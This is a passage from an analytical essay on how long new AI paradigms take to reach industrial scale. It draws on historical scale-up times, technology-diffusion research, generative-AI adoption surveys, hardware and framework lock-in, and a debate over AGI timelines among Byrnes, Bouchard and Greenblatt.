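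| Deep learning | 2012, AlexNet | 2019 by Byrnes's count | 7 years | Gaming GPUs, older neural-network research |
| Neuromorphic chips | 2014, TrueNorth | Not reached | 12 years so far | Chip factories, but little standard software |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Mid-2020, GPT-3 | 3 years | Frameworks, GPUs, TPUs, web text |
| Capsule networks | October 2017 | Not reached | 9 years so far | Frameworks, GPUs |
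| Diffusion models | June 2020 | Mid-2022 | 2 years | Image networks, GPUs, captioned pictures |
| State-space and linear-attention layers | December 2023, Mamba | July 2026, Kimi K3 | 2 years 7 months | Most of the transformer and its software |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | September 2024, o1 | February 2025 | 5 months, after secret work | Finished language models |
| Muon | Late 2024 | July 2025, Kimi K2 | Under a year | Everything except the optimiser |

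The seven methods that reached scale took about three years on average. If the Fifth Generation project, capsules and neuromorphic chips had all reached scale on the last day counted, the average would be about five years. Including Cyc on the same assumption would raise it to nearly nine. Both higher averages count too few years for any method that reaches scale later, and they are meaningless for a method that never does.

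Leaving Cyc and the Fifth Generation project out of the comparison is reasonable, because they never worked and the question is how long scale-up takes once a method has succeeded. The case for leaving out capsules is weaker, because their 2017 results on digits looked like a possible beginning, and people recognise a result as decisive partly because the method later scaled. Excluding capsules makes it look as if promising methods normally scale in three years, when that figure describes only those that turned out to be worth scaling.

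The durations seem to fall over time. The older successes took five to seven years, and Muon took less than one. But the later methods also required smaller changes. Expert systems needed new software and a new profession, and deep learning needed new frameworks and eventually new chips. Every later success in the table kept backpropagation, and Muon replaced one step in the training loop.

Comparing changes of similar size separates the two explanations somewhat. Adam, the optimiser that AdamW is based on, appeared in December 2014. Google used it to train the translation system it launched in September 2016, 21 months later. Muon took less than half as long to reach a model of the largest size. In network design, however, the later change took longer. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that very deep networks can learn, appeared in December 2015. AlphaGo Zero,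 one of the largest training runs of its time, used them by October 2017, 22 months later. Linear attention took 31 months from Mamba to Kimi K3, despite a much larger industry that could adopt it.

Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and choosing other milestones would shift each figure by several months. Still, the pairs suggest that much of the apparent acceleration comes from differences in the size of the changes. Small improvements could already spread within two years in the mid-2010s, when frameworks were still immature.

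The closest successful precedents in the table for a method that replaced gradient-based training altogether are expert systems, which took five to six years, and deep learning, which took seven. Neither had today's data centres or research budgets at the start, so a successor might well be faster, but no case in the table shows whether it would be.

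## How long firms and whole economies take to adopt

Deep learning took about seven years to scale up, and expert systems took five or six, but new technologies usually take decades to spread through the economy. If a new paradigm had to spread that widely before it could reach industrial scale, seven years would be far too low an estimate.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated that technologies took an average of 45 years after their invention to reach a country. They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data that start in 1820. The technologies include steamships, railways, cars, telephones, electricity, personal computers and the internet.

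Records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn worked out the date from the way its use grew later. After adjusting for national income, their model comes down to

logarithm of use = country's level + steady trend + *k* × ln(years since arrival)

where *k* is the same for every country. The last term grows quickly at first and then hardly at all:

From year 5 to year 6: ln 6 − ln 5 = 0.18.

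From year 50 to year 51: ln 51 − ln 50 = 0.02.

If use of a technology is still growing steeply in one country and has levelled off in another, the technology probably reached the first country later. The 2008 draft of the paper gives engine-powered merchant ships as an example. An American inventor patented a steamboat in 1788. The model's estimated arrival dates for such ships are 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria, so the lags after the patent range from 25 to 171 years.

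Comin and Hobijn tried the method on 1,278 combinations of country and technology, and in nearly a third of them it put the technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. They based their results on the 836 estimates that were both plausible and precise. In the draft, the median lag was 35 years, and some very long lags raised the mean to 47.

Newer technologies arrived sooner, with the average lag falling by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend began long before computers. Later studies with more technologies found similar average lags. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, by Comin and Martí Mestieri, puts the lag at 42 years for 25 technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, puts it at 41 years for 31. The averages in the 2026 paper include 49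 years for electricity, 14 for PCs and 6 for the internet.

Some of this acceleration comes from the way researchers count. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003 and they date the internet to 1983, so no country could have an internet lag of more than 20 years. Railways, which they date to 1825, had 178 years in which to show a long one. The choice of starting event matters too, as some of the technologies that Fink and colleagues added show:

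| Technology | Event that starts the count | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954, Bell Labs makes a silicon solar cell | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973, General Motors builds a prototype | 37 years |
| Wind power | 1978, a large, reliable turbine opens in Denmark | 23 years |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991, launch in Finland | 8 years |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001, launch in Japan | 7 years |
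| 4G mobile networks | 2009, launch in Norway | 2 years |

The mobile networks have short lags partly because the count starts only once customers can buy the service. Fink and colleagues also count everyone within range of a network, whether or not they use it.

Comin and Hobijn's 45-year average covers more than a hundred countries, so it is a poor guide to scale-up, which can happen in one. The United States and Britain adopted new technologies much faster than the rest of the world, according to Comin and Hobijn. The 45-year figure is more relevant to how long a new kind of AI would take to reach the average country.

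### Why factories were slow to use electric motors

A technology can also arrive early in a country and take decades to change how its firms work. New York and London had generating stations by 1881 (History News Network). Yet Paul David (1990) found that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent.

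A steam-powered factory usually had one huge engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. The belts all ran at the same speed, and owners stacked several floors around the engine so that the belts could reach the machines. The first factories to electrify mostly kept this system and just replaced the engine, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. They gained little. In the 1920s factories began to give each machine its own motor (unit drive). Owners could then place machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers the energy savings less important than the extra output firms got from the same workers and equipment.

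David's main explanation for the delay is that the old factories still worked. Owners would lose money by scrapping a steam-powered building early, so many waited until it wore out. Managers also had to learn by experiment how to organise an electric factory, and then hire and train people differently.

The first cause of delay should be weaker for AI, because a company can start using a chatbot without demolishing anything. The second may be just as strong. A law firm can give everyone a chatbot in a week, but if partners still check every document the way they used to, the firm may produce little more than before.

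### Brooks, Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes:

- A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- Hype can build up within months and die down just as fast.
- Deployment at scale typically takes software 20 years or more, and hardware longer.
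- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous use at scale.

These figures come from Brooks's experience and a handful of examples. His software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. The free version, Linux, followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. The period would be much shorter if it ended in the late 1990s, when Google was running its search engine on Linux. His hardware example is the self-driving car. He first heard a talk about one driving on a German motorway in 1987, and such cars are still a tiny share of the traffic in San Francisco, where he now rides in them.

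When a reader asked Brooks whether these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that there was no reason to think this time was different. Comin and Hobijn's results suggest otherwise, but they measured when technologies arrived, while Brooks is mostly concerned with mass use, which could remain slow.

Brooks's closest category to scale-up is what he calls a gold rush, when a method has worked in the laboratory and major improvements follow every six months or so. He counts his 20 years for software from a later point, when there is a solidly engineered product, so they are no reason to think that Byrnes's seven years for deep learning are too few.

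In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between new AI methods, the products developers build with them, and people's decisions to use those products. They argue that even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, the economic effects would take decades because organisations and institutions change slowly.

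Safety is one reason adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or setting insurance prices. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected doctors' own diagnoses.

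Adoption is also slow because much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Developers have to learn it by trying products out in each industry, and sometimes in each company. Where mistakes have serious consequences, they can only expand these trials gradually. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades of increasingly realistic driving.

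The argument is most convincing for medicine, transport and other work where a mistake can hurt someone. It is weaker for drafting emails or writing code that a programmer will test anyway. But employers seem to matter for ordinary office work too. Workers in Europe and the United States can buy much the same chatbots, yet *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in how many use AI. The age and education of workers and the mix of firms explain part of the gap. Use is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use. This is a correlation, and firms that encourage AI may have more work that suits it.

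### How fast people took up generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, has spread quickly by some measures. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. They modelled their questions on a government survey that had asked about computers since 1984, to compare the two technologies. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, 25 percent of workers used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, 27 percent used generative AI for theirs.

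The difference is larger when use at home counts as well. Nearly 40 percent of adults had used generative AI, whereas the internet took two years to reach 20 percent and the PC took three, according to Harvard Gazette (2024). The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises the figure for late 2024 to 45 percent, which suggests how uncertain such estimates are. The share rose to 54.6 percent in 2025 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, 2025) and to 62 percent by May 2026 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*).

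ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in two months, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025, a far larger audience than any earlier AI paradigm had.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison with PCs ignores cost and how much people use each technology. A PC was expensive, while anyone with a browser can try a chatbot for free. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as a user, just like someone who works with it all day.

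The comparison also depends on the starting date. Bick and colleagues count from the first mass-market product. Fink and colleagues date the PC's invention to 1973, and counting from then, it took 11 years to reach a quarter of workers. Generative AI took 12 years to reach a similar share counting from AlexNet, or seven counting from the transformer. ChatGPT's growth therefore shows how fast people adopt a cheap, finished product, but excludes the years researchers spent making one possible.

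### Used at all, used daily, changed the business

In the first version of the American survey, 26 percent of workers had used generative AI for their job, but only 9 percent used it every workday. It assisted with between 1 and 5 percent of all working hours. Users estimated that it saved them 5.4 percent of their time, which is much less when spread over the whole workforce:

26 percent of workers × 5.4 percent of their time ≈ 1.4 percent of all working hours.

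By early 2026, the time saved by using generative AI had grown to 2.2 percent, from 1.6 percent a year before, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. People may misjudge how long a task would have taken without help, which would make these estimates less accurate. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that nearly 90 percent of users turn to these tools every week, but only about a quarter do so every day.

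In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). But the share where at least half of workers use it is only 40 percent for occupations and less than 3 percent for job tasks.

Figures for firms vary even more. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, and in November 2025 it broadened the question from use in producing goods or services to use in any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that, under the old question, the share of businesses using AI grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. Under the new question, the share was 18 percent between November 2025 and January 2026. Comparing answers to the two questions would not give a valid growth rate, because a shop that used AI only to write advertisements could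 have answered no in October and yes in December. Sales and marketing is the most common use of AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

Another survey from November 2025 found that 78 percent of the American labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. A figure like that can be true alongside a much lower one. Suppose an economy has ten firms. Nine have 10 employees each and do not use AI. The tenth has 210 employees, of whom 105 use AI and 30 use it every day. Then 70 percent of workers are at a firm that has adopted AI, but only 10 percent of firms have adopted it, 35 percent of workers use it, and 10 percent of workers use it every day.

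Firms that use AI: 1 of 10, or 10 percent.

Employees whose firm uses AI: 210 of 300, or 70 percent.

Employees who use it: 105 of 300, or 35 percent.

Employees who use it daily: 30 of 300, or 10 percent.

But firm size explains only part of the gap in the real figures. When the Census Bureau weights firms by employees, its estimate rises only from 18 to 32 percent. The rest must come from differences in which firms took part, what the surveys asked and who answered. Allen suggests that some executives may overstate their use of AI because it looks good. They may also not know what their staff do. In the Census data, 23 percent of firms had workers who used AI for their tasks, more than the share that used it in a business function.

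Few firms report that AI has changed their business. Only 2 percent of firms in the Census data had reduced employment because of it, and most adopters used it in three or fewer functions. A National Bureau of Economic Research study found that around 70 percent of firms in four countries used AI, but more than 80 percent had seen no effect on employment or productivity in three years, according to IP Carrier's *NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026). Participating executives used AI an average of 1.5 hours a week. This resembles the early stage of electrification, when factories had electric motors but kept their shafts. It would also fit a future in which AI never becomes very useful to most firms, and three years is too short to tell which is happening.

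### How slow adoption can hold back scale-up

Developers can scale up a technology before most firms adopt it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT gave most people a reason to use a language model. Google built its first TPU because it expected heavy demand from just one of its own products, voice search. Similarly, General Electric and Westinghouse were large companies by the 1890s, when electric motors drove very little factory machinery.

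Developers do need money for the next training run, which usually costs more than the last. Broad but shallow use can provide a lot of it. If one in twenty of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users in late 2024 had paid $20 a month, the income would have been

15 million × $20 × 12 months = $3.6 billion a year.

Running the service would use up much of this. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said only that training GPT-4, its main model of 2023, cost more than $100 million, and $3.6 billion would cover a run several times as expensive as that. Subscribers can pay for very large training runs without their companies reorganising or even knowing that they use AI.

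Investors can also pay before customers do, but they may lose patience. Expert systems attracted plenty of money in the mid-1980s, but most companies struggled to use them and the market soon collapsed. The field had scaled up despite slow adoption, which then kept it from sustaining that scale. Japan's government supported its Fifth Generation project for ten years, even though the project found no market. Few investors would wait that long for a paradigm whose training runs cost billions.

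A new paradigm is therefore most at risk after its first successes, when the next training run costs too much for a research budget. If its products do what people already pay for chatbots to do, revenue could follow within months. If customers must first rebuild their operations, as factory owners did for electric motors, its developers may run out of money long before the customers are ready.

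## What a new paradigm could take over from deep learning

Byrnes expected a successor to need three to six years instead of seven because it could reuse much of what deep learning's developers had to build. Some of this would be useful to almost any method that needs a lot of arithmetic, but the rest is so specialized for deep learning that a different algorithm might get little use from it.

| What the industry has | Does its usefulness depend on the algorithm? |
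|---|---|
| Accelerators | Yes. They are fast mainly at multiplying large tables of numbers. |
| Frameworks | Largely. Their ready-made routines cover the operations that deep learning uses most. |
| General computing tools | Hardly. They run and monitor programs of any kind. |
| Parallel-programming skill | In part. Some algorithms do not split into pieces that can run at the same time. |
| Money | Indirectly. Investors have to believe in the method or in the people behind it. |
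| Willingness to fund large runs | Indirectly. Someone has to show that larger runs give better results. |

### Chips and the hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available computers and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the long period in which deep learning lost. By the end of the 1980s researchers had both backpropagation and convolutional networks, but they ran them on ordinary processors, which move all data between memory and the calculating circuits through one narrow channel. That channel was too slow for multiplying large tables of numbers.

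Researchers knew by the early 1980s that neural networks needed parallel hardware. Few companies wanted to build it, because ordinary processors were improving so quickly, by roughly a thousand times between 1980 and 2010, that a specialized chip could be obsolete soon after it was ready. According to Hooker, most of the parallel machines built in the 1980s were suited to logic programs. The few chips built for neural networks had too few buyers to fund a second version.

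Software also favoured symbolic AI. AI students learned Lisp and Prolog, which handle logical statements well but are awkward for neural networks, so most people who worked on neural networks had to write in lower-level languages such as C++.

Hooker blames unsuitable hardware for much of the gap of about three decades between the algorithms and their acceptance. Hardware cannot be the whole explanation, since ImageNet did not exist until 2009 and researchers with a fast chip in 1995 would have had few labelled photographs to train on. Hooker concedes that it is hard to establish whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

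Her worry about the present is that chips are becoming more specialised again. She puts the cost of a new chip at $30 million to $80 million and the development time at two to three years, and reports that a chip pays off only if people will use it for more than three years. Designers therefore aim at methods that already have customers. Even a popular technique can wait a long time for support. Pruning, for example, sets unimportant parameters in a trained network to zero. In principle, this saves a lot of work:

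Full table: 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 multiplications.

With 90 percent of the parameters at zero: 100,000 useful multiplications.

But if the zeros are scattered across the table, a standard routine still carries out all million calculations. When Hooker wrote, the first chips that could skip some of the zeros had only just reached the market.

Money is less of an obstacle than it was in 2020, since $80 million is now less than the cost of one large training run. Time is still a problem, and would be a much bigger one for a method that needed chips made from new materials, for which Hooker cites lead times of 10 to 20 years.

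A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* asked Byrnes whether GPUs would be useful for a very different kind of AI. He replied that they would probably work well enough after some software development, though they would not be the best possible chips. GPUs were made for graphics, and people already run many algorithms on them that are not neural networks. He expected researchers to do this development early, while hardly anyone was paying attention to the method. Another reader agreed that a translation for GPUs would probably exist, but said that devising and implementing it could take years if the method was very inefficient in its original form.

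Both have some historical support. When Raina and colleagues moved sparse coding to a graphics card in 2009, it ran at least five times as fast, though it gained far less than layered networks did. Recurrent networks are a less encouraging case. Researchers published linear-attention and state-space versions, which make better use of a GPU, only in 2020 and 2021, long after GPUs had become standard. By then the transformer had already replaced recurrent networks in most language models, so researchers had not needed to wait for these versions. A new paradigm without such a substitute would have had to wait for a version that used GPUs well.

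### Why frameworks favour familiar operations

A framework such as PyTorch gets its speed from kernels, routines that experts have tuned for one operation on one kind of chip. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) argue that this makes unusual ideas steadily harder to try. Accelerators perform best with large, carefully tuned kernels, so framework developers concentrate on a small set, which researchers then use to build their models. Compiler developers have little reason to support anything else because few people ask for it.

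While working on capsule networks, Barham and Isard found that capsules ran reasonably well on an ordinary processor, but that no tuned kernel existed for them on a GPU or TPU. Capsules handle small groups of numbers instead of single ones, so a convolutional capsule layer adds several dimensions to a calculation that is already difficult to schedule on an accelerator.

One option was to have a program generate the kernel. When Barham and Isard tested this on ordinary convolution, the generated code could still be eight times slower than the tuned version after an hour of searching. Tensor Comprehensions, one such program, took about 17 minutes to find code that beat a hand-tuned GPU routine, but a large model contains many routines. The easiest and fastest solution was to rewrite the capsule calculation as a series of operations that TensorFlow and PyTorch already supported. Barham and Isard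 found that this meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than the calculation required.

To see why that matters, take a chip that can move 1,000 gigabytes a second and a step that needs 1 gigabyte:

Necessary data: 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001 seconds.

A hundred times as much: 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 seconds.

If the arithmetic itself takes a thousandth of a second, the chip spends almost all of its time waiting for data.

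*Tensor Comprehensions* (Vasilache, Zinenko and colleagues, 2018) had described the same problem a year earlier, observing that newly invented operations run much more slowly than established ones. The tool it introduced recovered some of the lost speed with little effort. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018), both at Princeton University, report that they used it to train a capsule network 2.2 times as fast, in what they believed was the quickest PyTorch version at the time. They did not have to design a chip or a new framework.

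Capsules might have failed even with better software. They did poorly on small colour photographs, which is reason enough for most researchers to lose interest. But slow code also meant fewer experiments, and a method that needed many experiments to become good would have been held back most.

The transformer's code was also inefficient at first, but its results were good enough that companies used it anyway and later paid experts to improve the code. FlashAttention, a kernel that avoids storing the full table of comparisons between words, appeared in 2022, five years after the transformer, and made some training setups about three times as fast (Byrnes, 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 without it.

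How much speed a new method would lose at first depends on the quality of the early code. Byrnes guesses that tuning can make a careless first version perhaps 20 times as fast. For a price comparison, he cites nanochat, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that uses about $73 of rented computing to train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests.

Small run with code 20 times slower: $73 × 20 = $1,460.

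Large run with code 20 times slower: $100 million × 20 = $2 billion.

A university group can afford the first figure, but hardly any company would pay the second for an unproven method. People can therefore show that a new algorithm works on a small scale even with poor software. The software becomes a serious obstacle later, when the method should have enough supporters to get the kernels written.

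### Seven years or forty-one

The debate over what a new paradigm could take over from deep learning sharpened in October 2025, when Yarrow Bouchard published *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a person's mind can. Bouchard expected a new paradigm to eventually handle unfamiliar problems better than LLMs. But she thought it extremely unlikely that such a paradigm would go from conception to AGI within seven years, even if somebody discovered it soon.

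Byrnes asked her to imagine hearing a similar forecast in 2018: within seven years, a method that existed in a paper or two, and that almost nobody took seriously, would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers. AI would go from being unable to pass a school science test to passing doctoral exams and solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He wrote that anyone would have called this extremely unlikely, yet it happened with LLMs.

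Bouchard answered that the result depends on where one starts and stops. She counted 41 years between backpropagation in 1970 and AlexNet, which she dated to 2011, and 73 between the first mathematical model of a neural network in 1943 and AlphaGo's victory in 2016. She also cited two researchers who published their own plans for reaching AGI in 2022. LeCun said in 2024 that carrying out his plan would take at least another decade, and probably much longer. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a 25 percent chance that people would understand intelligence by 2030. She regarded both figures as goals more than forecasts.

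Byrnes counted the seven years from a method's last obscure paper, after which the method is too impressive to ignore. He accepted that development from the first obscure paper usually takes far longer. Many little-known approaches have already been in development for decades, so most of a new paradigm's 41 years could have passed by the time it attracts attention.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the intervals are separated. Byrnes thought it reasonable to start near even odds that the later stage would take seven years or less, and said he would not have objected if Bouchard had put her chance below 20 percent. She described her view as an intuition from watching the field. Both were discussing AGI, so their dates provide little evidence about industrial scale.

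The comparison with 2018 is also a weak test of how much a new paradigm could take over from deep learning. The LLMs of that year used backpropagation, GPUs and existing frameworks, so their rapid rise shows how quickly a method can grow when it inherits nearly everything. Bouchard's figure of 41 years is for a method that inherited very little and had to wait for chips and data. A successor's timeline would fall somewhere between the two, depending on how well the method suits existing hardware.

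### Tools, skills and developer communities

Byrnes told Bouchard that LLM developers in 2018 lacked tools that now exist, and named PyTorch and JAX. She pointed out that PyTorch was already available then. He agreed that he should have said the tools had improved, and added that he was thinking of all the tools that support a large training run. Engineers need software to start programs on thousands of machines, save a model's state in case a machine fails, compare settings and show how training is going.

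Most of these tools work regardless of what a program calculates. Docker packages a program with the other software it needs, so that it runs the same way on any machine, and Kubernetes distributes these packages across a data centre. Developers created both for ordinary internet services, and machine-learning engineers adopted them later. Bouchard accepted that such tools could help with applications nobody has anticipated, but doubted that PyTorch could.

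How much of a software framework a new paradigm could reuse depends on how different it is from deep learning. A method that still learns from gradients could use PyTorch's automatic differentiation, even if its networks looked unfamiliar, while one without gradients could use only the parts that store arrays and run calculations on accelerators. JAX is more flexible than PyTorch and already has users outside deep learning.

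Skill in parallel programming transfers less evenly. Engineers have learned how to divide a model among chips, how to combine results and how to keep the chips busy while data travels between them. That knowledge helps only if most of the algorithm's work can happen at the same time. Suppose that 5 percent of it has to run in strict order:

Time on 1,000 chips, compared with one: 0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.051.

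Speed-up: 1 ÷ 0.051 ≈ 20 times.

Even with a million chips, the speed-up would be only 20 times, and more experience would not increase it unless someone changed the algorithm. But a new paradigm could also be easier to divide among chips than deep learning. Backpropagation has to send error information back through the whole network, whereas the brain seems to learn through local changes, as Hooker notes. An algorithm that learned through local changes might need less communication between chips.

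Communities of developers also take time to form. Quinn, a writer on the forum LessWrong, raised this in the exchange that led Byrnes to his seven-year figure. Quinn later pointed out that a single company developing the new paradigm needs only enough tools for a few internal teams, which it can make quickly, but that if many companies are to compete with it, they need public software that strangers can learn and trust.

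Google released its photo search two years before TensorFlow, which fits the distinction. Another participant in that exchange added that a new approach might begin inside a company and stay secret until it was strong enough to matter, avoiding most of the academic delay. Quinn conceded that a method unlike today's could rise quickly, but still thought a slow rise more likely. Industrial scale requires software that outsiders can use, so the slower kind of community still matters.

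### Who would pay for an unorthodox method

Bouchard's strongest practical objection was that basic AI research is hard to fund. She noted that even Sutton, who is famous, has said so. Someone whose paper contains the key idea for AGI might be unable to get a grant and be working on a chatbot for a drive-through restaurant.

Some investors have since put large sums into alternatives. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, when it was less than three months old. Its investors include Nvidia and Samsung. At Hooker's upper estimate of $80 million per chip, that would pay to develop about a dozen new chips. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025, according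 to press reports. Early in 2026, newspapers reported that David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, was seeking around $1 billion for a company focused on reinforcement learning.

These sums show that investors will fund approaches other than larger LLMs. They are weak evidence against Bouchard's point about unknown researchers, because all three founders were already among the best-known people in the field. Their methods may not be very unorthodox either. LeCun wants systems that learn to predict how the physical world changes, and Silver wants systems that learn from their own experience, but both have built their careers on neural networks trained with gradients. Sutskever's company has said little about its method.

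LLMs also make it harder for a rival to attract attention. Byrnes expects a new paradigm to struggle to raise money until it does something that LLMs cannot, and LLMs can already do a great deal. AlexNet could stand out more easily because it only had to beat programs that had barely improved for a year.

Alexander thinks this problem would solve itself. While LLMs keep improving as companies make them larger, the leading laboratories have little reason to risk their budgets on something else. If that improvement stopped, he expects the laboratories would be confused for a few months and then try existing alternatives. Because the data centres already exist, they could quickly give a promising alternative enough computing power to train a model as large as the human brain.

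That is the most persuasive part of the case for a faster scale-up. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards, and years passed before anyone risked a hundred million dollars on a training run. A company that believed in a new method today could reassign chips within weeks, though while chips and power are scarce it would have to take them from paying customers or other research. But Alexander's estimate of a few months holds only if the alternatives are already developed enough for a laboratory to recognise which one deserves the chips. If researchers have tested them only on toy problems, because nobody would pay for more, some of the early work would remain to be done.

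### Would weaker versions come first?

If Byrnes is right in *Foom & Doom 1* that a gaming GPU and at most 30 person-years of research could suffice, a new paradigm would not need most of what it could take over from deep learning. He estimates that the paradigm would go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years or less. Over two years, 30 person-years is the work of 15 people. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years he thinks the same progress requires in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs.

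He has two main reasons. The cortex, the outer layer of the human brain, looks much the same throughout and learns everything from language to engineering, so he infers that a fairly simple algorithm can learn all of that. He also thinks that most of the difficulty lies in making such an algorithm useful at all. Unlike LLMs, which get a quick start by imitating human text, a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did in chess. Once it could reach human level, it would need little further research to go past it. He expects a full training run to take perhaps a couple of weeks, because researchers would rather spend a few months making the algorithm faster than wait a year for a slow run.

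Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that before anyone learned to train a superintelligence on one gaming GPU, somebody would train a weaker and more expensive version on a huge cluster. He expects this to happen more than a year earlier, with a system good enough to automate large parts of AI research. Developers might also combine an early version with an LLM, which would make its arrival look like a continuation of existing progress. He thinks the core of a modern LLM is simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, yet developers needed many years to get this far.

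He supported his reply with figures from Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of its training, a version of AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt estimates the gain at 1.9 standard deviations of skill among human players.

Extra computation: 40 ÷ 15 ≈ 2.7 times.

Gain for ten times the computation: 1.9 ÷ log₁₀(2.7) ≈ 4.4 standard deviations.

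He thinks the real gain was smaller, since progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and uses a range of 2 to 4. Going from a skilled amateur, 2 standard deviations above the median player, to far beyond any human, at 7.5, means climbing 5.5:

At 4 per tenfold increase: 10^(5.5 ÷ 4) ≈ 24 times the computation.

At 2 per tenfold increase: 10^(5.5 ÷ 2) ≈ 560 times.

Greenblatt's own rounded estimate is 30 to 300 times the computation. For AI in general, he expects a slower gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computation around the level of the best humans. If that rate held for the whole improvement, it would take nearly 40,000 times the computation. The estimate depends heavily on this rate, which nobody has measured for an unknown algorithm.

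Byrnes accepted that Go is a useful comparison but drew a different lesson from it. He compared LLMs to the older Go programs, which played quite well, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors, which suddenly overtook them. Greenblatt answered that LLMs would then automate a lot of human work before the new paradigm arrived. He added that the paradigm would still need vast computing resources and a year or two to beat the best people, which is very different from a few researchers with a gaming GPU.

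Another reader argued that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many improvements that were each useful on their own, because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at once. If there were 20 such improvements, researchers who had found six might have an AI that was expensive to run or no better than an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could take years. Byrnes replied that nobody would be impressed by those partial versions, because LLMs could already do the same things. His short interval begins only when the new paradigm can do more than LLMs can.

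The whole value of the inheritance turns on this disagreement. Greenblatt gives the example of an early version that needs a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime. With the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, that comes to

1,000 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁷ FLOP,

or about 10,000 times AlphaStar's training run. Only a few companies could attempt it, and they would need big clusters, good kernels and a lot of money, most of which they already have. If Byrnes is right instead, tens of thousands of people could train the system, and none of that equipment would give the large companies much of an advantage.

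Past methods mostly support Greenblatt's view. Diffusion models made poor pictures for five years before they made good ones, and the first AlphaGo learned partly from human games before AlphaGo Zero learned without them. These cases make what Byrnes expects less likely, but they cannot rule it out because neither involved an algorithm like the brain's.

### How much tuning a new method needs

A working method may still need years of small improvements before it is efficient. If these improvements add up to a large efficiency gain, and each takes long experiments to find, a new paradigm would have to repeat the process with its own algorithm. Byrnes examined whether this had happened with LLMs.

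*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier finding that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers tested important innovations by removing them from small models, and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, which they assessed from the literature, accounted for less than another tenfold. Multiplied together, the two gains come to less than 100-fold, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

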